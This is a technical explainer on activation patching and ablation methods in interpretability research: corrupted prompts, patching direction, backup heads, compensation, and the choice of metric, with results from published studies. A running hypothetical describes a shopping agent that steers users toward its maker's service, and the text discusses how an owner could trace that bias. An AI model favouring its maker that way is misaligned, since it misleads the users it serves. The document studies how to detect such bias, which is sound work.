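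Suppose a head signals that the answer is the second name in the sentence. Patching between the clean prompt and "John and Mary … Mary" could reveal the head, because the answer moves to the first name, but using "Mary and John … Mary" instead would not, because the answer is second in both prompts. A researcher using only the second contrast might conclude that the model ignores position. Even changing all the names misses the part of the computation that determines that the answer should be a name, since every version of the sentence still calls for one.

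Published IOI studies differ on this choice. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the right answer. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) use a third name there, so the prompt repeats neither of the earlier names and gives the model little basis for preferring one. A patch then has to create a preference instead of reversing the one produced by Zhang and Nanda's swap.

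Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent". For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object. The benchmark therefore specifies the corrupted versions of every prompt, so that it tests all methods on the same contrasts.

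Some of the benchmark's corrupted prompts for multiple-choice questions change the symbols that label the options, for example from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that this contrast mainly finds connections that match an option to its label. They instead keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so that patching traces how the model relates the question to the options. Both contrasts are valid, but for different research questions. A user who wants to know how a model recalls science facts could take a ready-made dataset and end up mapping how the model handles the labels A to D.

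### Noise or a similar word

In their ROME study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a sentence by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. They therefore needed no second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had.

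For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers. They corrupted the subject and then restored the clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the ROME study's claim that recall happens in the early-middle MLP layers. With token replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. The choice of corruption therefore strongly affects how well the plot supports a claim about where factual recall happens in the model.

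Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, however. On addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, token replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So users can't correct for noise by scaling its results down.

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head in GPT-2 small and averaged over 500 prompts. They also varied which tokens they corrupted. In one version they changed the second "John", either to "Mary" or with noise. In the other they left it alone and corrupted the two earlier names, either with unrelated names or with noise. With logit difference as the metric, the sweeps detected these heads:

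| Corrupted tokens | Method | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Duplicate token heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Second "John" | Noise | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Replacement | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

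Here the choice of tokens to corrupt mattered far more than the choice between noise and replacement. Zhang and Nanda repeated the sweeps with two other metrics. Corrupting the earlier names revealed all three name movers in five of the six combinations of method and metric, but only one when they used replacement and measured probability.

This pattern arises because S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. If the corrupted prompt still contains both "John" and "Mary", restoring these heads can redirect the name movers to "Mary". If it instead reads "Alice and Bob … John", there is no "Mary" to attend to, so only a head that carries the name itself can bring it back. A user who ran only one of these sweeps would miss either most of the name movers or all of the S-inhibition heads, and the grid would still look clean. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices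 of token to corrupt when a prompt has more than one that matters.

### How noise disturbs the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks parts of the circuit as well as removing information. After token replacement, the name mover heads attend as they do on clean prompts, except that the two names swap roles. When noise is added instead, their attention to the correct name drops from 0.58 to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name.

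That drop alone is weak evidence. A model that can't read the second name has no basis for choosing between the other two, so its attention might split between them even if the information were removed cleanly. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads. After token replacement, this brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, a full recovery. After noise, it reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal, presumably because noise was still reaching them by other routes.

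Results on other tasks also favour replacement. Hanna and colleagues' greater-than task asks GPT-2 small to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected four heads that earlier, more elaborate studies had also found. With noise, the results were scattered and mostly highlighted other heads. On the task of completing Python documentation, noise again gave messier results, but both methods picked out the two heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt. Patching may therefore find the strongest components even when the corruption is poorly chosen.

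Zhang and Nanda call their evidence about disrupted mechanisms tentative, and they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters. They would use noise only if no similar word exists or the tokens won't align. The noise level also needs tuning. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that at a level slightly below the one in the ROME study, the model can still recover the right answer, so the patch has little to restore.

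### Matching lengths and positions

A patch normally copies an activation to the same token position in the other run. If the corrupted prompt has one extra token near the start, every later position holds a different word, and the result reflects both the intended contrast and the misalignment. Words of similar length can differ in their number of tokens, and the count depends on the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) generated prompts separately for each tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that every substituted name stayed a single token. On some tasks it also discarded pairs of unequal length. Anyone who swaps one company's name for another needs to check token counts too.

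To average effects by position over a dataset, a researcher has to know that position 7, for example, means the same thing in every prompt. Equal length within each pair doesn't ensure this. Many automated searches avoid the problem by adding up a connection's scores over all positions, but positive and negative effects can then cancel. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 small. It changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they repeated one method on different samples.

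Haklay and colleagues have a language model label spans of text by their role, so that spans of different lengths can count as the same position. For example, "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both become "Subject". The language model drafts three labelling schemes from samples of the dataset and merges them. Haklay and colleagues accept the merged scheme if it fits at least 80% of the sampled prompts, and accept its application to the whole dataset if at least 90% of the prompts receive valid labels. Three attempts were usually enough.

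The resulting circuits were about as faithful as circuits based on human labels, but only when the language model's input also showed which tokens most influenced the model under study. Without that information, it put all four digits of a year into one span on the greater-than task, whereas humans separate the first two digits from the last two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the validity thresholds, but Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not. These models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation is that the program checks only whether every token has one label and the labels come in the right order, so incorrect labels can pass.

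Models that write out their reasoning add a further difficulty, because their long responses follow prompts of different lengths. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) handles this by using positions in the response to define the patch locations. Patching selected tokens recovered only 16.2% of the difference between the two output distributions in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Patching the same number of random tokens consistently recovered less, by factors of roughly 2.3 to 8.1, so the selected tokens clearly matter.

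### Narrow and wide contrasts

Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small changes to the prompt to explore and large ones to confirm. A small change helps identify what a component responds to. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both words with random ones shows which components take part, while replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" shows which component depends on which word. To confirm a finished circuit, the researcher needs prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. If the prompts vary only the names, a circuit that is missing the components that handle positions could pass.

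Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used both kinds of contrast to study why language models miscount letters. A clean prompt might be "The number of a's in apple is". To corrupt it, they changed the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. They kept a pair only if the correct count scored higher than the average of the competing counts in the clean run and this margin shrank by more than 0.5 in the corrupted run.

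The second condition guards against a common failure. The usual patching score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a tiny gap produces meaningless scores. Wu and Barez give an example from a marketing quiz. The model's preference for the right option was −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one. A circuit that reached 0.10 therefore scored 2.15, more than twice the score for perfect recovery. On another question, the model did better on the corrupted prompt than on the original.

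Filtering can make patching results less representative, though. Datta and colleagues studied why models miscount, but they patched only prompts on which the model leaned towards the right count. Most of the models they tested counted about as well as random guessing, so these prompts were an untypical part of the task.

Any patching result applies only to the kind of prompts the researcher tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Wu and Barez found that results from a single prompt can be unreliable even for that prompt. They searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits made of 1,000 of its 32,491 connections. A circuit based on the whole dataset recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits based on single prompts recovered less than 50% on average when tested on the same prompts. In one case, a prompt's own circuit failed on it, but small circuits from other IOI sentences worked.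 Wu and Barez attribute this instability to noise in the fast approximation they used to score connections, so the results don't show that GPT-2 uses a new mechanism for each sentence. The instability is still a good reason to average over many pairs.

For some behaviours, no corrupted prompt is the obvious choice. When Haklay and colleagues studied gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns, they saw several reasonable options, each of which would highlight different components. Rather than pick one, they used mean ablation over all four versions of their prompts.

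### Generating the pairs automatically

A program can reliably generate matched pairs when it also generates the clean prompts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used an algorithm to generate pairs of logic problems with the same format and length. The problems in each pair differed only in a fact or a rule, so that the model should select a different premise. A user's existing prompts are harder to corrupt because their structure varies.

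*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that attempts to generate corrupted prompts. It can replace a named person or place with another of the same type, replace a word with another single-token word of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, but these changes preserve the answer and are for testing a circuit the user has already found. The library warns users who try to find a circuit with them, because the original and altered prompts would have no relevant difference to trace.

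Before running a search on an imported dataset, the library grades the data green, yellow or red. It checks, among other things, that the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the answers are single tokens, the model answers correctly often enough and the logit difference is large enough to trace. These are sensible checks that a newcomer could easily forget.

There is much less evidence that the generated prompts are good. In the main trial on custom data, Seth and colleagues used 334 rows of harmful and benign requests with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The length filter kept 265 pairs, and patching with the resulting circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal. But the dataset already contained both kinds of request, so the trial tested how well the library aligns and filters pairs, not how well it writes them. The circuit's score stayed the same when the library paraphrased the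 prompts and changed by 0.05 when it reversed roles. That could mean the circuit is robust, or that the library found little to change. Seth and colleagues warn that their methods may find nothing to change in safety-related prompts or prompts for instruction-tuned models, and recommend that users write the corrupted versions themselves.

The grades also don't establish that a pair isolates the intended difference. A harmful and a benign request can have equal lengths, single-token answers and a large gap in refusal, and still differ in topic and tone. Patching would then trace harmfulness, topic and tone together. Someone has to read the pairs with the research question in mind to catch this.

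CircuitKIT also includes search methods that need no corrupted prompt. Seth and colleagues tried one, CD-T, on IOI in GPT-2 small. The circuit it found reproduced the behaviour well, but 12 of its 15 highest-ranked components were MLPs, and none were among the 15 attention heads the researchers had taken from the published circuit. One likely reason is that, without a contrast between prompts, the method also gives high scores to components that do the processing needed for any sentence.

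## Patching direction and backup components

A patch can go in either direction between two prompts. Denoising pastes clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The Eiffel Tower experiment was an example, since it patched the Colosseum run to bring back "Paris". Noising pastes corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Ablation with zeros or a mean works like noising because it also removes information from an otherwise normal run. A component can have a large effect in one direction and none in the other.

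### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary circuit in which component C reads the outputs of components A and B, and only C affects the circuit's output. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

Suppose C is an AND gate, which is on only when A and B are both on. Noising either A or B turns C off and changes the output. Denoising only A in the corrupted run leaves B off, so C stays off and the patch appears to do nothing.

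Now suppose C is an OR gate, which needs only one of A and B. Noising A has no effect, because B keeps C on. Denoising A alone turns C on.

| Patch | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A or B alone | Output breaks | No effect |
| Noise C | Output breaks | Output breaks |
| Denoise A or B alone | No effect | Output restored |
| Denoise C | Output restored | Output restored |

Noising therefore finds every part of an AND gate but only C in an OR gate, and the reverse is true of denoising.

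Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, where A and B each contribute a share of C's output and both noising and denoising detect them. They also point out that most automated circuit searches use noising, so these searches tend to miss parts of OR gates. A search that removes connections one at a time will usually keep one branch of an OR gate, because that branch becomes necessary once the other is gone. Fast gradient approximations score every connection with the rest of the model intact, so they can miss both branches.

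A faithfulness test won't reveal the missing branch, since one branch is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The omission shows up only when someone removes the supposed circuit from the full model and the behaviour survives. Chen and colleagues propose searching by both noising and denoising, then comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable cutoffs, or some ADDER connections will be put in the wrong group.

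### One neuron that restores everything

A strong denoising result can also reveal very little of a circuit. In the "Nobel Peace" example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model predicts "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

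Noising shows that the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" completely, because its saved activation comes from a run where both words and the head were clean. That activation already includes their effects, so restoring it doesn't show which earlier components contributed.

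Similarly, restoring one late component in the shopping agent might bring back a recommendation for the maker's service, but it wouldn't show which earlier components recognised the maker or compared the prices.

### How much the directions disagree in real models

Real components output vectors and aren't simply on or off, but the gap between the directions has an exact form. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive it from four runs. If $Y$ is the output score, then

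$$\underbrace{(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}})}_{\text{noising effect}} - \underbrace{(Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})}_{\text{denoising effect}} = \text{interaction}$$

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. When the outputs are 1 and 0, it is +1 for an input to the AND gate above and −1 for an input to the OR gate. It is zero for an ADDER gate, where contributions add up.

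Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by both effects. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In larger models, it fell to 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. The choice of direction therefore matters less when the two prompts are similar, which is another reason for the agent's owner to change only who profits.

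Neither patching direction ranks components correctly in general. Noising understates the importance of the backup name movers, heads in the IOI circuit that matter mainly when the name movers are missing. Denoising assigns almost no importance to the duplicate token heads, which are useful only while other heads are active. Compiled models like the ones Miller and colleagues used would rarely expose either problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 Tracr programs.

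### The Hydra effect

Backup components are OR gates found in trained models. Wang and colleagues discovered the first well-known case when they ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small and other heads began copying the name instead. They suspected that dropout during training had encouraged this redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole layer at a time with activations from other prompts. For each layer they compared two quantities:

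- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher ablates the layer and later layers respond.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. Later layers were making up for the loss, and in the middle of the network they restored about 70% of it. If a layer there added 2 to the answer's logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

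That 70% combines two processes. In one, a later attention layer increases its own contribution, as expected from an OR gate. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. In the other, late MLPs that normally push the top answer down do so less because the ablation has already lowered it. No component takes over the lost function in this second case, although the ablation looks just as harmless. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

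### How general the compensation is

The 70% figure comes from ablating whole layers in one model on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on text of the kind used for training. They found compensation for many later-layer heads in every family, but no fixed percentage. For the same head, compensation could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

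Some of this compensation is a side effect of the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has more effect on the logits. This happens even when the removed head is in the last layer, where no later component can replace it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of the compensation on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication.

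This side effect depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, resample ablation reduced the divisor on 91%, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

They also found individual neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes, and that cancel less when that head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt, so a user can't correct for them with a single list.

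Partial cancellation is common even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it reversed stronger contributions more strongly. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the correction, making the layer look less important than it is. GPT-2, the source of much of what researchers know about patching, does not show this pattern, so users of newer models may see more compensation than in the standard examples.

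Ablation is still useful despite these problems. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after losing most of their measured effect. Mistakes are most likely with components of moderate importance.

### Finding backups by removing the main component first

A perfect backup can't be found by ablating components one at a time in the intact model. It has no effect there, and neither does a component that the model never uses. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank heads by how much their effect grows:

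$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of main components, $u$ is the head being scored, and $z_M$ is the model's logits when the set $M$ is ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens that are probable under the intact model. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero. A backup scores high because its effect appears only in the first term.

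They tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $S$. Of the 141 candidate heads, the eight backup name movers from the published circuit counted as right answers. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
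|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating heads singly | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The replacement value makes little difference here, probably because each score compares two ablations that use the same value. The choice of $S$ matters much more. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and with similar damage to the model, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The method had been detecting backups for the name movers specifically, rather than any head that becomes sensitive in a damaged model.

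Even when a ranking has an AUC of 0.94, users still have to judge which heads are backups. With zero ablation, the top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included about six. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be backups that the original study missed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and stopped the top eight heads from responding, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they did the same with eight random heads.

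The evidence from other models is weaker, because nobody has labelled their backups. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help continue repeated text, then also removed the ten heads their method ranked highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads along with the original four. But a gradient-based method that uses only the intact model did slightly better on average, so the clear advantage of Gong and colleagues' method on IOI may not carry over. Their method also needs a main component to start from, which the user has to identify some other way.

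### When removing a component changes nothing

In the same experiments, GPT-2 small began with a logit difference of 2.57 between the right and wrong names. Removing all three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and removing the eight backups instead lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. A user who removed only one of the two groups could conclude that its heads hardly matter.

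If ablating a component changes nothing, the rest of the model can produce the same output without it, at least on these prompts and with this replacement. The model may still use the component when it is intact. Suppose the owner of the shopping agent finds a head that copies the maker's name into the recommendation, ablates it, and gets the same recommendation. The head could be irrelevant, or it could do the copying in every normal conversation, with a second head taking over only when the first is removed. In the second case, deleting the first head would leave the bias in place.

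A component that restores nothing by itself in denoising may still be necessary, as A and B are in the AND gate. For a null result in either direction, the easiest check is to patch in the other direction. For a suspected backup, the user can also compare the head's direct effect with the damage from ablating it. A large direct effect with little damage suggests compensation, and identifies the head as the main component to use in conditional co-ablation.

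### Separating direct from mediated effects

An ordinary patch mixes what a component sends straight to the output with what it does through others. Path patching separates the two. To test the connection from A to a later component B, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's corrupted activation, but hold all the components between A and B at their clean values. B's input now differs only in what it receives directly from A.
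3. Let B and everything after it respond to the changed input, and measure the output.

If the researcher treats the final output as B, every component after A stays fixed and the result is A's direct effect. Suppose an ordinary patch on A lowers the logit difference by 2. If the direct effect is zero, A affects the output only through later components. If the direct effect is also a drop of 2, the net contribution of later components is zero. If the direct effect is a drop of 6, later components made up for two thirds of the loss.

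In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, path patching reveals the structure that denoising the neuron did not show. The behaviour survives if the researcher corrupts every path except three: "Nobel" to the head, the head to the neuron, and "Peace" to the neuron. Denoising needs only two clean paths, "Nobel" to the head and "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes the restored signal to the neuron by itself.

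Path patching holds later components fixed, which also keeps backups from responding, so it can reveal a head that seems unnecessary under ordinary ablation. It measures what that head contributes when the model runs normally. To predict what the agent would recommend with the head deleted, the owner still needs ordinary ablation, which lets the backups respond.

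## Choosing what to measure

A patching or ablation experiment also needs a metric to turn each run's logits into a single number. A component that shows a large effect under one metric can show little or none under another.

### Five metrics

A model converts its logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives token $t$ the probability

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

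In the table, $r$ is the right answer to the clean prompt and $w$ is a wrong answer.

| Metric | Definition | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_r - z_w$ | Preference between two chosen answers | Whether the right answer rose or the wrong one fell |
| Log probability | $\log P(r)$ | How likely the right answer is among all tokens | Further gains once the answer is nearly certain |
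| Probability | $P(r)$ | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Most changes when the answer is very unlikely or nearly certain |
| Accuracy | 1 if $r$ has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Whether the model's answer changes | Any change too small to alter the answer |
| KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence | $\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$ | Any departure from the clean run's predictions | Whether the departure concerns the behaviour under study |

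The logit difference is also the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, because the sum in the softmax cancels out.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it matches the way a transformer computes. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and if we ignore the normalisation step before the logits, that vector adds a separate amount to the logit difference. For example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 always adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on everything else in the run.

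If a patch raises the right answer's logit by 2 relative to every other logit, the right answer's probability changes from $p$ to $pe^2/(1 - p + pe^2)$.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 2 |

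The same contribution looks more than 70 times as important in the second row as in the first when measured by probability. If the right answer has one main alternative, accuracy changes only in the second row. Log probability works well for unlikely answers but barely changes in the third row.

Heimersheim and Nanda plotted these metrics for a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appeared as a jump in probability. The right answer's rank changed abruptly around layer 15 and hardly at all elsewhere. A user who saw only the probability plot or only the rank plot could conclude that a single layer is decisive.

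Accuracy is more useful for confirming a finished circuit, when the user wants to know whether the model still gets the answer right. Users can also measure something inside the model, such as the attention from the name mover heads to the indirect object, which is a good metric for finding the components that control those heads.

### A negative head that probability missed

In Zhang and Nanda's sweeps on IOI, using probability as the metric hid GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which push down the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original right answer fell to 0.03. A patch can't take a probability below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03.

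The effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so the cutoff of two standard deviations put the detection threshold for negative heads at −0.027. A head had to remove nine tenths of the remaining probability to reach that threshold. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected even though it removed almost three quarters of that probability. Logit difference has no lower bound, and the sweep found both negative heads when it used that metric.

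The size of the problem depends on the corruption. With noise, the right answer kept an average probability of 0.13, which left enough room to detect both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the sweep detected neither head, though logit difference could still reveal them. Probability has a similar limit near 1. If an agent recommends its maker's service with a probability of 0.99, ablating a component that restrains this preference can raise the probability by at most 0.01.

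Using probability as the metric can also change where a mechanism seems to be. Zhang and Nanda also patched the prompt's other tokens in their factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
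| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The ROME study proposed that the model recalls facts at the last subject token. Probability supports that claim much more strongly than logit difference does, and when noise is used to corrupt the input, the choice of metric determines which position has the largest effect. The pattern also held in GPT-J and with more or fewer layers patched at a time. The ratios can't show which metric is more accurate. But probability exaggerates effects that raise an answer above the alternatives, so it could produce a sharp peak even if many positions contributed.

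### Damage that looks like recovery

A serious weakness of logit difference is that it can rise when a patch simply damages the model. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so the damage lowers that answer's logit more than the correct answer's.

Suppose a model's logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, where "Rome" has a probability of 0.82 and "Paris" 0.015. Patching a component disrupts the model, and the probability of "Rome" falls to 0.018 and that of "Paris" to 0.0067. The logit difference rises by 3, to −1. The gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 8, so the patching effect is 3/8, or 0.38. By this measure, the component restored more than a third of the clean behaviour, although "Paris" has become less likely and the model now mostly predicts unrelated words.

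Heimersheim and Nanda's remedy is to inspect the two answers separately. Log probabilities are safer here than logits, which have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of the predictions. In the example, both log probabilities fall, which reveals the damage.

A patch that only makes the wrong answer less likely is harder to interpret, because suppressing a wrong answer can be part of the mechanism, as it is for the S-inhibition heads. As a further check, users can compare the patch with a random change of the same size. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) does this for three small models that can consult a helper for a score penalty, and adjusts each patch's measured effect for that of the random change.

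Another check is to specify in advance where the patch should have no effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests whether activations that encode a practical constraint can steer a model away from a tempting shortcut. It measures the gap in log probability between the correct answer and the shortcut. The patch passes only if it widens the gap by more than 1.0 when the constraint applies and changes it by no more than 1.0 when the constraint is absent. General damage to the model would probably shift the gap in both conditions.

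The agent's owner could easily mistake general damage for the removal of a bias towards the agent's maker. Ablating a component that the agent needs for any coherent advice weakens all of its preferences, including that one.

### Negative components and scores above 100%

Negative components also make it harder to judge a whole circuit. Suppose the helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and the negative ones subtract 2, so the full model scores 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the negative components also scores 4, so it appears perfectly faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

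KL divergence helps because it penalises a circuit for being either more or less confident than the full model. It also compares every token, so omissions whose effects cancel out for two names may show up elsewhere. However, it also registers changes unrelated to the task. It can fail numerically too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, because the computer had rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. Software can avoid this by working with log probabilities throughout.

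Datta and colleagues used two metrics in their study of letter counting. For patching, they measured the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of its two main competing answers. They avoided probability here because it becomes unstable once the correct answer has dropped out of the top predictions. To measure suppression, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's actual answer and tracked the difference across layers by converting intermediate states directly into predictions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, "1", by about 30 percentage points. Patching gave weaker evidence of suppression, mainly from one head in the last layer with a consistently negative effect of 10–15%.

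The MIB benchmark has two scores that treat negative components differently. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the model, where 0 corresponds to ablating everything and 1 to the full model. Mueller and colleagues define the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

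Higher CPR is better, so a method can improve its score by finding circuits that outperform the full model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that one method owed most of its CPR lead on MIB to such overshoot. CMD, where lower is better, counts overshoot as an error, but it can also penalise a method that correctly gives negative components high importance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that such a method will include those components in small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD.

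*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. The agent's owner has the second aim. If a circuit favours the maker more strongly than the full agent does, it leaves out whatever parts of the agent reduce the bias, and CPR would give it a higher score for leaving them out.

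### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually report one score for many prompts, and the order of the arithmetic can change that score. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 3 and 0.4 after ablation.

$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{(3 + 0.4)/2}{(4 + 0.1)/2} = 83\%$$

$$\text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{0.4}{0.1}\right) = 238\%$$

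The circuit loses about a sixth of the behaviour by the first calculation but more than doubles the behaviour by the second. The result on the second prompt changed by only 0.3, but that prompt dominates the average of ratios because the full model had almost no preference there.

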